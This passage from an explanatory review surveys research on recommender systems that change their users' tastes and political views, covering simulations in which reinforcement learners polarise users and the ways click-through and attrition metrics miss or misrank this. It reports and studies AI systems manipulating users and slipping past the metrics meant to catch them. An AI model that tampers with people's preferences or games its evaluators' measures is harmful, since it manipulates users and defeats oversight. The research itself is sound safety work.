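| Adventure | 64.5% | 67.6% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Comedy | 64.5% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Fantasy | 60.3% | 64.9% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Science fiction | 74.9% | 81.2% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

The safer policy had the higher CTR in every genre, so comparing these policies by long-run CTR favours the less harmful one. Its CTR was higher partly because it recommends films that users become more likely to click on as their tastes change. A reinforcement learner that arrived at such a policy would be exploiting user tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition, even though its users would be safer. The comparison does not show how much harm a policy would cause if it took changing tastes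 into account but had no penalty for harm.

### Users who ration their clicks

In these simulations, users respond to each recommendation without considering how it might change them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, study people who notice that a feed is changing their opinions and click less to protect themselves, unlike Shirali's users in the previous section, who refused items to teach the recommender.

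An opinion x runs from −1 (against some proposal) to 1 (in favour), and u is the position of the recommended article. After a click, the opinion becomes

αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u,

where x₀ is the person's original opinion. If the person doesn't click, the article has no effect and the opinion drifts back towards x₀:

(αx₀ + βx)/(α + β).

In the main numerical example, α is 0.25 and β is 0.2. A person's opinion starts at −1, and the service keeps recommending articles at 1. If the person always clicks, their opinion ends up at 0.375, mildly in favour of a proposal they had strongly opposed. If they then ignore four recommendations in a row, it falls to −0.95.

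Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare three rules for clicking, with recommendations in blocks of eight. Some users always click. Others halve their clicks in each block until they stop. Adaptive users check their opinion at the end of each block and make three fewer clicks in the next one if it has moved by 0.1 or more. Their formulas imply that an adaptive user's clicks per block fall from eight to five to two, then stay there. Utility is half the share of recommendations clicked minus half the distance between the user's current and original opinions. The long-run results are below.

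| Rule | CTR | Opinion at the end of a block | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always click | 100% | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Adaptive | 25% | −0.99 | 0.12 |
| Halve until zero | 0% | −1 | 0 |

With these preferences, CTR is highest for the person who is worst off by their own standard, so a service that compared its users by CTR would mistake the most changed person for the most satisfied. Who is worst off depends on how much people mind being changed. For someone who cares mainly about the content, always clicking is at least as good as the adaptive rule. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to people whose friends also influence them, and again finds conditions in which users prefer the adaptive rule even though they consume less.

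Rationing clicks protects users only if their opinions return to where they began once they stop clicking. Even the adaptive user's opinion reaches 0.32 after the two clicks in each block, before six refusals bring it back. If the change were permanent, rationing would only delay it. Users would also have to notice the change, which is hard if the opinion they judge by has changed too. The service in the main example never responds to refusals, but a long-horizon learner might, by keeping each change just small enough that users don't cut back.

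### Short-horizon training

Tampering helps a learner only if it counts later clicks, so one proposed remedy is not to count them. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the reasoning that a learner trained over short periods can't detect slow changes in its users, so it should not learn to cause them. This works in the example of the left-wing reader. A learner that counts clicks from at most eight recommendations loses clicks by showing a right-wing article, so it learns not to. Only right-wing articles change this reader, so their views stay the same.

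The remedy is much weaker when people already click on the content that changes them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user who sees five of 100 items at a time. For about half of the items, a click raised the user's interest and ignoring the item lowered it, while the effects were reversed for the rest. A policy that always showed the items the user was currently most interested in, which is the best choice for immediate clicks, soon drove the user's interests to extremes and narrowed the feed to the same five items. A policy that maximised long-run clicks did this fastest. Even random recommendations eventually led to extremes, though much more slowly.

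Jiang and colleagues had more success when they constantly added new items, so that no single item came up too often. This stopped the drift under random recommendations and two standard bandit methods, but not under the two policies that had exact knowledge of the user.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compare short and long horizons directly. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that the feed is likely to satisfy. The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, judged by three sets of preferences:

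| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-horizon policy | Long-horizon policy |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The first row shows the engagement that a service would see, which is 31% higher under the long-horizon policy. Judged by users' original preferences, however, that policy's value to them was slightly negative. The short-horizon policy did better by those original preferences, but its users' preferences also shifted. Measured by the gap between the first two rows, the shift was 3.72 under the short-horizon policy, about half the 7.57 under the long-horizon one.

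Making a learner short-sighted is also harder than it looks. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner that cooperates loses 0.5 points now and gains 1 point in the next round. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should never cooperate, and ordinary training produced that result. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The resulting learners often cooperated, even though the reward and the discount factor were the same as before.

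Even without this selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeats its last action, so when it cooperates, it is probably also receiving the benefit of having just cooperated. Its estimates wrongly attribute that benefit to its current action.

Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect of selection in a simulated news service. Selecting among 20 recommenders by how accurately they predicted clicks made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. They proposed rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This removed most of the cooperation in the game but was not effective in the news simulation.

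Companies do something similar when they try many policies and keep the ones with the best long-term results. Even if each policy is trained only on immediate clicks, a three-month retention test could favour one that happens to change its users in profitable ways.

Short horizons also have drawbacks. *RecoMind* points out that training for immediate responses can produce repetitive and narrow feeds, which is one reason for the growing interest in longer horizons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that Pinterest has deployed rewards for long-term engagement on several parts of its service. Neither paper is evidence of tampering, but a company that returned to short horizons to prevent tampering would give up some of the gains from longer ones.

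### How much depends on the assumed dynamics

One objection to all these simulations is that the researchers decided how recommendations change people. Krueger and colleagues say that users in their news simulation shift "by construction". Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to change users, and note that not all real settings will be like that. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified.

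The papers' assumptions also conflict. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, showing people an article always makes them more interested in its topic, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's, showing partisans an opposing article makes them keener on their own side. Both papers cite research on real people, which found that a fake news story seems more accurate to people who have seen it before and that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that opinions return to their starting point if people stop clicking.

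Small differences in these rules can reverse the outcome. In one of Jiang and colleagues' simpler models, each showing of an item multiplies the user's interest in it by 1 + k. Suppose a service shows the same item 20 times to two users who each start with an interest of 1. If k is 0.1 for the first user, their interest grows to 6.7, and they are heading toward obsession. If k is −0.1 for the second, their interest shrinks to 0.12 as they get bored.

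The simulations therefore can't show how common user tampering is. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. A real learner would also have a harder task than Kasirzadeh and Evans's, because it would have to detect slow effects among millions of items and noisy users. Better predictions of existing tastes might bring in more clicks more easily.

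The researchers did not build the three-phase strategy into that simulation. The learner worked it out from clicks alone, with no information about users' politics or the polarisation rule. Unlike the agents in the next section, it was not rewarded for manipulation. This is good evidence that if some change in users reliably leads to more clicks, and a learner looks far enough ahead and has enough data to find it, training will tend to produce a policy that causes the change.

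Data from real services are hard to interpret because a user's feed can change after an intervention even if their tastes do not. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which users temporarily saw more of one kind of content. It attributes the long-run change in their feeds to the recommender learning about tastes they already had. The old policy had rarely shown them that content, giving them few chances to reveal an interest in it. If someone clicks on more cookery videos after the service promotes them for a month, the click log alone can't show whether they came to like cookery or already liked it.

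## A test of both metrics on deliberately manipulative policies

In a simulation, an experimenter can read users' beliefs directly and so answer questions that a click log cannot. Matthew Sparr did this in his January 2022 master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a learner that earned a point for any click polarised its users as an unintended by-product. Sparr instead gave two learners rewards they could maximise only by changing users' political views, then compared their CTR and attrition with those of ordinary policies.

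### How the simulated users click, change and leave

Each user has a political belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right). Just over half the users come from a left-wing group centred on −0.5 and the rest from a right-wing group centred on 0.3. Nobody starts beyond 0.8 in either direction. Articles have positions on the same scale. The recommender chooses one of seven equally wide categories, from far left to far right, and the simulation picks the article's position at random within it.

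An article's effect depends on d, its position minus the user's belief. The change in belief is proportional to

d(1 − d²).

For a user at −0.2 and an article at 0.3, d is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.375, so the user moves right, towards the article. For an article at 1, d is 1.2 and the formula gives −0.528, so the same user moves left, away from it. Attraction turns into repulsion at a distance of 1. Sparr took the attraction from a standard model of how opinions spread, and the repulsion from the same research on opposing views that Kasirzadeh and Evans used.

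Other factors make the change larger or smaller. One is a kind of trust in the service, which starts at zero and grows with each click, so a new user's views hardly change. Beliefs also become harder to make more extreme as they approach either end of the scale.

For equally open-minded users, the chance of a click depends only on the distance between the article and the user's belief, and it falls as that distance grows. A user at −0.8 is as likely to click on an article at −0.7 as a user at 0 is to click on one at 0.1.

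Whether users leave depends on their satisfaction, which starts at its maximum of 1. Each click raises it by between 1% and 10%, chosen at random, and each ignored recommendation lowers it by a similar proportion. When satisfaction falls below a threshold, the user may leave, with probability

1 − satisfaction/threshold.

If the threshold were 0.4, a user whose satisfaction had fallen to 0.3 would have a 25% chance of leaving.

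### Five policies and 1,000 test users

| Policy | How it chooses | What earns a point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks a category at random | (no training) |
| Baseline | Samples categories for 25 recommendations, favouring those with more clicks, then shows whichever has the best CTR so far | (no training) |
| Ordinary | Learned | Any click |
| Polarising | Learned | A click on a far-left or far-right article |
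| Depolarising | Learned | A click on a lean-left, centre or lean-right article |

The ordinary policy, which Sparr calls "no manipulation", also loses a point when a user leaves. Sparr trained all three learned policies with a deep-learning version of Q-learning. Their only information about a user is the category of each of the last 100 recommendations and whether the user clicked, so they have to infer the user's beliefs from clicks. The polarising policy needed longer training than the ordinary one, which Sparr attributes to the added difficulty of shifting users' preferences.

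Sparr then ran every policy on the same 1,000 simulated users, with up to 500 recommendations each:

| Policy | CTR | Attrition | Users' beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 1.00 | Almost unchanged |
| Baseline | 0.61 | 0.20 | Seven narrow clusters |
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.15 | Main peaks near −0.5 and 0.25 |
| Polarising | 0.59 | 0.18 | Two clusters, near −0.8 and 0.8 |
| Depolarising | 0.51 | 0.23 | Peaks near −0.25 and 0.25, and a smaller one at 0 |

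The polarising policy drove its users to both extremes. It first showed users who leaned slightly left or right articles they already liked, which built trust, and then switched to more extreme ones. It also showed far-left articles to users who leaned right. Sparr writes that this nudged them left, but according to the formula it would push them further right. The policy's CTR was still only two percentage points below the baseline's, and it lost fewer users than the baseline did.

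### How much the gaps mean

The fairest comparison for the polarising policy is the ordinary one, because both came from the same kind of training. Attrition was 0.18 against 0.15. If the two groups were independent samples of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.15 × 0.85/1000 + 0.18 × 0.82/1000) = 0.0166,

so the gap is about 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The gap between the polarising policy and the baseline is smaller still, at 1.1 standard errors.

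The two groups weren't independent, because both policies were tested on the same users. The significance of the gap therefore depends on how many users left under both policies, which can't be calculated from the two rates. If all 150 people who left under the ordinary policy also left under the polarising one, the gap would be 5.6 standard errors, and if none of them did, it would be 1.7. A small overlap is more plausible, because attrition was highest among people with extreme views under the ordinary policy and among centrists under the polarising one.

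Deep Q-learning can produce noticeably different policies from different random starting points, and Sparr reports no repeated training runs or error bars. A second run might have put the polarising policy level with the ordinary one, or well behind it. Sparr also writes that nearly all of the baseline's users stayed to the end, which is hard to reconcile with an attrition rate of 20%. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence about which policy would usually score better. The belief changes are much larger, and they are what one would expect from the rewards.

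### Why the metrics hardly register the change

Under each policy except the random one, users ended up near the middle of a category. The midpoints of the seven categories are −0.86, −0.57, −0.29, 0, 0.29, 0.57 and 0.86, and the clusters in the table are all close to one or more of them. Someone who keeps getting articles from one category drifts towards its centre and clicks more as they get closer. Once a user has reached the far left, they click on far-left articles as often as a centrist clicks on centrist ones, so the policy lowers CTR only while it is moving people.

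That drop in overall CTR shrinks the longer people stay. As an invented example, suppose a policy gets a CTR of 30% during the 50 recommendations it takes to move a user, and 62% after that. Its CTR is 58.8% over 500 recommendations and 61.7% over 5,000. A designer who started measuring after the first 50 would not see the drop.

In this model, attrition depends on the same clicks as click-through rate, so it is not an independent check. Under the random policy, the first users left after about 30 recommendations, of which they had typically ignored 25 and clicked on five. Users are therefore unlikely to leave until they have ignored about 20 more recommendations than they have clicked on. A user who clicks more than half the time will rarely reach that point, whatever is happening to their beliefs. Like Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, this one leaves out people who click, regret it and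 quit.

Attrition does add useful information about how clicks are spread across people and over time. The baseline had the highest CTR but lost more users than the ordinary policy did. Sparr suggests that the baseline spends longer than necessary learning what people like, and some leave in the meantime. The ordinary policy learns faster but avoids extreme articles, so it gets fewer clicks from people at the extremes. However, attrition does not measure whether anyone's politics have changed.

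The overall attrition rate also doesn't show who left. Under the polarising policy, attrition among centrists was close to 50%, because they had the furthest to move and so had to sit through more unappealing articles than other users. Sparr's starting distribution implies that about 15% of users are centrists. On that estimate, roughly 75 of the 180 people who left were centrists, and the other 850 users had an attrition rate of 12%, which is lower than the ordinary policy's rate for all users. Most users the policy pushed to an extreme were already on that side, and few of them left.

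A breakdown by political group would have given an evaluator a much stronger warning than the average did. But on a real service, the evaluator would have to infer those groups from clicks made before the policy began, since later clicks would reflect beliefs the policy had already changed.

### Would the scores stop anyone?

Both manipulative policies had higher attrition and lower click-through rates than the ordinary one. Sparr considers this a strong argument against deploying them, because a company might not think the influence was worth the lost users and clicks.

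This is partly true. An attrition gap of three percentage points may be uncertain with 1,000 users, but a large platform could easily detect it. About 2,450 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it, by the rule of thumb given earlier.

The protection is weaker if the company's existing system resembles the baseline. The polarising policy would then lower CTR from 61% to 59% and attrition from 20% to 18%. A designer who cared mainly about retention might well launch it. Even a designer who rejected it would have no reason to suspect manipulation, since most unsuccessful changes produce slightly worse scores.

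Sparr's main worry is people who set out to change users' views for political reasons, money or ego. Someone with that aim could accept losing a few more users. Sparr adds that more training, other algorithms or more carefully designed rewards might reduce those losses.

The depolarising policy is a further problem for using these scores as a safeguard. Of the three trained policies, it had the lowest CTR and the highest attrition. Its attrition was eight points above the ordinary policy's, or about 4.6 standard errors on the same assumption of independence. Sparr's explanation is that, unlike the polarising policy, it could not use repulsion. It had to move far-right users toward the centre gradually, first with right-wing articles and then with lean-right ones, and some left along the way.

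A company that used CTR and attrition to screen for manipulation would therefore reject the moderating policy before the polarising one. Both policies count as manipulation because neither gives users a say in whether their views change. But if extreme views are the worse result, the metrics rank the policies in the wrong order. A policy scores worse on these metrics for showing people articles they don't yet want, regardless of how those articles change their views.

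The ordinary policy had the best attrition rate and a good click-through rate, but it also greatly changed what users believed. By the end, no far-right users and relatively few far-left users remained, partly because people with extreme views were more likely to leave. The remaining users had gathered around two peaks, close to the initial centres of the left-wing and right-wing groups. Sparr notes that one could call this more polarised, since the average distance between users grew, or less polarised, since fewer people held extreme views. Which description is better depends on the measure of belief change, discussed in the next section.

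### Political feeds with real users

Sparr chose the rules by which articles change minds, so the simulation can't show how many users a real service would lose under a policy like this. No one has published the churn of a recommender trained to polarise the public, but several experiments have altered real political feeds and recorded both opinions and use. Opinions changed far less than in Sparr's simulation, and use sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed about the same.

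In one experiment, the feed that moved opinions was also the more engaging one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. About 82% of those who switched said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

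Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change in opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people had followed conservative activists while it was on and kept following them afterward. They don't show that the new opinions caused the extra use, or that X intended either effect. Still, a company comparing the two feeds by engagement would have chosen the one that changed people's views.

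Behaviour can also stay the same while beliefs about other people change. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky around the 2024 American election. A feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People with this feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share significantly more or less. After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with a third feed, which reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific users, than with the engagement-based feed.

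Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the nearest real equivalent of Sparr's two manipulative policies in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week, showing some people fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and others more. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the other party became 2.1 points warmer among people who saw fewer of these posts and 2.5 points colder among those who saw more. Neither reranking had a significant effect on the number of daily sessions or the share of posts that people liked.

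A later version of the study, published in *Science*, did find a drop in use. ScienceBlog reports that people with the less hostile feed spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged with what they saw at a slightly higher rate. The Decoder also reports the drop in time and likes. A designer might therefore have preferred the less hostile feed when using a rate such as CTR, but would have preferred the original when using viewing time.

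*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, all meant to have social benefits. The 9,386 participants used them on desktop computers for up to six months around the same election. Some promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from credible sources. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X.

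These losses are much smaller than the one under Sparr's depolarising policy, probably because the rankings changed only part of each feed and did not keep pushing users until their views moved. Across the three platforms, participants with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences than people with the standard ones, so the extra time on X is not a sign that people liked the new feeds. Stray and colleagues found the clearest declines with the ranking that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes, and both appeared to increase time on X.

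## Measuring changes in what users want and believe

The researchers who altered real political feeds could ask people about their opinions. A company usually has only logs of choices that its own recommendations influenced. If a listener plays more jazz in June than in January, the company can't tell from the logs alone whether their taste has changed, because it may have recommended more jazz.

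Some change is also normal and welcome. People often have to try something to find out whether they like it, as *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) points out, and platforms decide much of what they get to try. Tastes change with age and new friends, too. Measuring the policy's influence therefore requires a comparison path, an estimate of how the same listener would have changed under a different policy. The difference between January and June is not enough, because it can include changes the policy didn't cause.

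### Inferring hidden preferences

Carroll and colleagues, whose simulation of short and long horizons appeared earlier, propose a way to make this comparison before a policy goes live:

1. Estimate each user's preferences from the lists they have seen and the items they chose.
2. Predict how those preferences would develop under the new policy.
3. Compare the result with a path that the designer has some reason to trust.
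4. Train the policy with a penalty for departing from that path.

For the estimate, they represent a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, u and x. The item's value to the user is u · x, the sum of the products of matching numbers. They assume that the chance of choosing an item is proportional to

(the item's share of the list) × exp(β × u · x),

where a higher β means less random choices. A listener who picks jazz from a list that is nine-tenths jazz has therefore revealed little about their taste.

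A neural network takes a user's history as input and outputs probabilities for different values of u. The choice formula turns these into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next list, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the choices people made. The designer needs some such formula to infer preferences from choices, because logs don't record preferences.

To predict the effect of a new policy, the program uses that policy to pick a list, draws a simulated choice from it, adds the choice to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected path. Existing users need an extra step because earlier policies may already have changed them. A second network estimates their initial preferences from their later choices, so that the program can replay their history under another policy.

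Carroll and colleagues use two trusted paths, which they call safe shifts. One keeps users' preferences where they started. The other is the path that preferences would take with random recommendations. Ideally, they would use the path of someone who could see everything available and choose freely, and random lists are a practical substitute. The measured shift is

Σₜ E[uₜ · xₜ − uₜ(reference) · xₜ],

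or how much more the chosen items are worth to the user's current preferences than to the reference ones.

Suppose a listener values music as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Value of a pop track | Value of a jazz track |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After three months with the policy | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| After three months of random recommendations | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With the policy, the listener now plays seven jazz tracks and three pop tracks in a session. The session is worth 6.5 by their current preferences, 3.4 by their original ones and 4.2 by those they would have developed with random recommendations. The shift is 3.1 relative to the original preferences and 2.3 relative to those developed with random recommendations. A learner that maximises engagement is trained on the 6.5 alone. The penalised learner maximises a weighted sum of all three values, so it gains less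 from tracks that are attractive only because of its own influence.

### Exact and estimated shifts

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could read. The network learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each, collected under a mixture of policies. The table compares exact values with the network's estimates for two long-horizon policies, one of them trained with the penalty. (Both policies learned by interacting directly with the simulated users.)

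| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | No penalty, exact | No penalty, estimated | Penalty, exact | Penalty, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Original | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| With random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Total | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

By the exact values, the penalty worked for the long-horizon policy. Users got far more of what they had originally wanted, and the total rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but it was 30%, which left engagement below the 5.71 of the short-horizon policy without a penalty. A company comparing the long-horizon policies by engagement would choose the one that shifted preferences most. The short-horizon policy did not face this trade-off. With the penalty, its engagement rose from 5.71 to 6.20, and the shift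 from original preferences fell from 3.72 to 2.59.

The penalised long-horizon policy also chose items that suited users' original preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28). This could be a fault in a real service, since a pop listener who has come to like jazz on their own would keep getting pop. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences from changing, which is one reason they combine several standards.

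The estimates correctly rank the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, but they greatly understate the unpenalised policy's harm. Its exact shift from original preferences was 7.57, and the estimated shift was 4.30. The estimates are even less reliable when the difference between policies is small. Carroll and colleagues trained a second penalised policy entirely on the network's simulated choices, and its exact total was 15.52, slightly below the first one's 16.05. Its estimated total was 15.15, above the first one's 14.87, so the estimates rank the two in the wrong order. An evaluator could use such estimates to find a policy that shifts preferences a great deal, but not to enforce a precise limit.

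The estimates of current preferences held up when the researchers gave the network a somewhat wrong choice formula. A wrong formula also tends to predict choices less well, so a company could notice the problem in its own data. A deeper limitation is that the method counts whatever explains the next choice as a "preference". The guest who can't stop eating potato chips would appear to have a strong preference for them, and a policy that made the chips harder to resist would appear to have made the guest value them more. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't capture long-term preferences.

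### Clicks on items that people did not initially favour

In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) compare clicks with what simulated users favoured before receiving any recommendations. They present each item on its own, so that neighbouring items can't influence the result, and record the probability of a click. The items with the highest probabilities are the user's favourites. Alongside CTR, the researchers report the favourite click-through ratio (FCTR), the share of clicks that go to favourites.

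Their Manipulation Score combines the two. Let D be the list under test and U the same items ranked by the user's initial preferences. Then

Manipulation Score = exp(A + B)

A = (FCTR of U − FCTR of D) / (FCTR of U + FCTR of D)

B = (CTR of D − CTR of U) / (CTR of D + CTR of U),

with A or B set to 0 if it is negative. A list scores 1 if it neither lowers FCTR nor raises CTR, and the maximum is e², about 7.4.

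One of their examples is a traveller choosing between a fast, expensive trip and a slow, cheap one, with a slight initial preference for the fast trip. A third option is slower and more expensive than the cheap trip. Nobody should want it, but it makes the cheap trip look good by comparison, which psychologists call the decoy effect. When the list starts with the fast trip, CTR is 25.6% and the fast trip gets half of the clicks. When the list starts with the cheap trip and the decoy, CTR rises to 26.4% and the fast trip's share of clicks falls to 24%. The second list has a Manipulation Score of about 1.44.

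Most of that score has little to do with the decoy. Zhu and colleagues also give figures for lists with a middling trip in place of the decoy. In these lists, moving the favourite from first to third leaves CTR at 26.6% and cuts the favourite's share from 45% to 21%, because users are less likely to look at the third item. The list with the favourite third scores 1.43 by the same formula. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a psychological trick that wins clicks from a ranking that puts the favourite too low.

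For a more realistic test, they used a model of clicks trained on Chinese web-search sessions, with 35,000 queries and five results shown for each. They compared three algorithms. DeepFM and LambdaFM score each result separately, while SetRank takes account of the whole list. Half of the training data came from a policy that always found the order with the most clicks, and half from one that ranked by initial preference.

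| Ranking | CTR | FCTR | Manipulation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| Order with the most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

Here CTR rewards getting people to choose things they did not initially favour. A lower FCTR alone would not show this, because FCTR also falls when people click on all their old favourites and try something new as well. Multiplying CTR by FCTR gives a rough check. Favourites received about 16.4 clicks per 100 results when results were ranked by initial preference, but 12.8 in the order that got the most clicks, so some clicks shifted from favourites to other results.

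The training data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. As the share of data from the click-maximising policy rose, CTR generally rose and FCTR fell for all three algorithms. A company that retrains on its own logs could therefore unintentionally train a new policy to behave like the old one.

Those tests concern influence within a single list. For changes over repeated recommendations, Zhu and colleagues define Preference Shift, which compares a user's ranking of favourites at the start with their ranking in round r:

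Preference Shift = 1 − (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × (overlap of the top d items)/d,

where the sum runs over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is 0 if the ranking is unchanged and 1 if the two rankings have nothing in common. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how much the lower places count. Suppose a listener's favourite genres were pop, rock and jazz, in that order, and are now jazz, pop and rock, with the rest unchanged. Preference Shift is 0.63 if p is 0.5 and 0.15 if p is 0.9. Whether a shift of a given size is large thus depends heavily on a number that the evaluator picks.

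The absolute figures can mislead for another reason. Zhu and colleagues used a simulation built from logs of NetEase's games to compare two kinds of neural network, each with and without the player's latest clicks as input. All four versions learned from the logs of a reinforcement learner that maximised clicks.

| Policy | CTR | FCTR | Preference Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by initial preference | 43.8% | 100.0% | 0.650 |
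| GRU, ignoring latest clicks | 46.4% | 69.7% | 0.758 |
| GRU, using latest clicks | 48.6% | 63.7% | 0.766 |
| DIN, ignoring latest clicks | 45.3% | 69.2% | 0.757 |
| DIN, using latest clicks | 48.1% | 67.4% | 0.764 |
| Reinforcement learner | 55.2% | 56.8% | 0.774 |

Even the policy that always followed users' initial preferences had a Preference Shift of 0.650, so the difference between another policy's shift and 0.650 is more informative than that policy's shift alone. The versions that used the latest clicks had higher CTRs and slightly larger shifts. However, when most of the data came from the policy that followed initial preferences, the versions that ignored the latest clicks had the larger shifts.

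A higher Preference Shift is not always worse for the user. In another of their simulations, items varied in a hidden quality, and better items took less of the user's limited time. A policy that planned ahead moved users towards topics with better items. Its CTR was lower than that of ranking by initial preference for the first nine rounds and higher from the tenth, partly because its users stayed longer and users who had left counted as not clicking. FCTR fell from 67% to 28%, and Preference Shift rose from 0.002 to 0.020. Zhu and colleagues treat this as greater manipulation, although the users may have been better off.

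They also conclude from the log-based experiments that recommenders can manipulate real users. That conclusion is too strong, because the users in these experiments are models of people's clicks. "Initial preference" is also a model's prediction, based on logs from services that already ranked what people saw.

### What a news app's logs leave out

These calculations all assume that the evaluator knows what someone saw before they chose. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) shows how far a real service's records can fall short of this. Park audited six months of logs from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The audit distinguishes between the interests users selected in their profiles, the articles on their logged recommendation lists, and the articles they opened.

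| Comparison | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| User's most-clicked category was among their stated interests | 77.2% | 61.5% |
| Overlap between stated interests and the three most-clicked categories | 0.228 | 0.161 |
| Clicked article was on that day's recommendation list | 11.3% | 9.1% |

(For the first two rows, "chance" means giving each user someone else's stated interests. For the third, it means lists of the same length drawn from all the articles recommended to anyone that day.)

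The overlap is the number of categories in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 0.2, the same as for someone who selected politics, sport and culture but mostly opened stories on politics, business and world news (one shared category out of five). Profiles seem to describe users well by the first measure, but they leave out most of what people read by the second. The mismatch was largest among people with very few clicks, so part of it may be noise.

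The third row matters most for inferring preferences. Nearly nine in ten clicks did not come from that day's logged list, and about two thirds of all clicks came through headline sections. An analyst who applied Carroll and colleagues' method to these recommendation lists would treat each list as the menu a user chose from, but most choices would not be on it.

Conclusions about variety also depend on whether an analyst uses recommendations or clicks. The largest category made up 37% of recommended articles and 69% of clicks. Some of that gap arises because a few clicks can't cover many categories. When Park compared equal numbers of recommended and clicked articles for each user, the largest category's share was still about seven percentage points higher among clicks. The recommendations were more varied than what people read, but that isn't evidence that the recommender narrowed anyone's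 taste.

Park could not observe whether a recommended article appeared on the screen, or whether it was recommended before or after the click that day. The logs also didn't record how long people read. Most importantly, the app kept only the current version of each user's profile. If someone added business to their interests in May after months of business headlines, the data would look as if they had wanted business news since January. The audit can compare what people say they want with what they click, but it can't measure any change the recommender caused in either.

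### Which changes are wrongful?

Even with better logs, researchers would still disagree about which changes to prevent. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. Researchers draw the lines between these in at least three ways. Some treat any large departure from a baseline as suspect, some object to changes the user would reject on reflection, and some object to changes produced covertly.

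The table gives four ways the listener who preferred pop in January could have come to enjoy jazz by June, and shows whether each test would flag the change as a problem.

| How the listener came to enjoy jazz | Departs from baseline | Rejected on reflection | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| They asked the service to introduce them to it, and are glad | Yes | No | No |
| The service quietly added jazz because jazz fans listen for longer, and they are glad | Yes | No | Yes |
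| The service did the same, and they miss enjoying their friends' music | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The service announced that it would promote jazz, and they objected then and still do | Yes | Yes | No |

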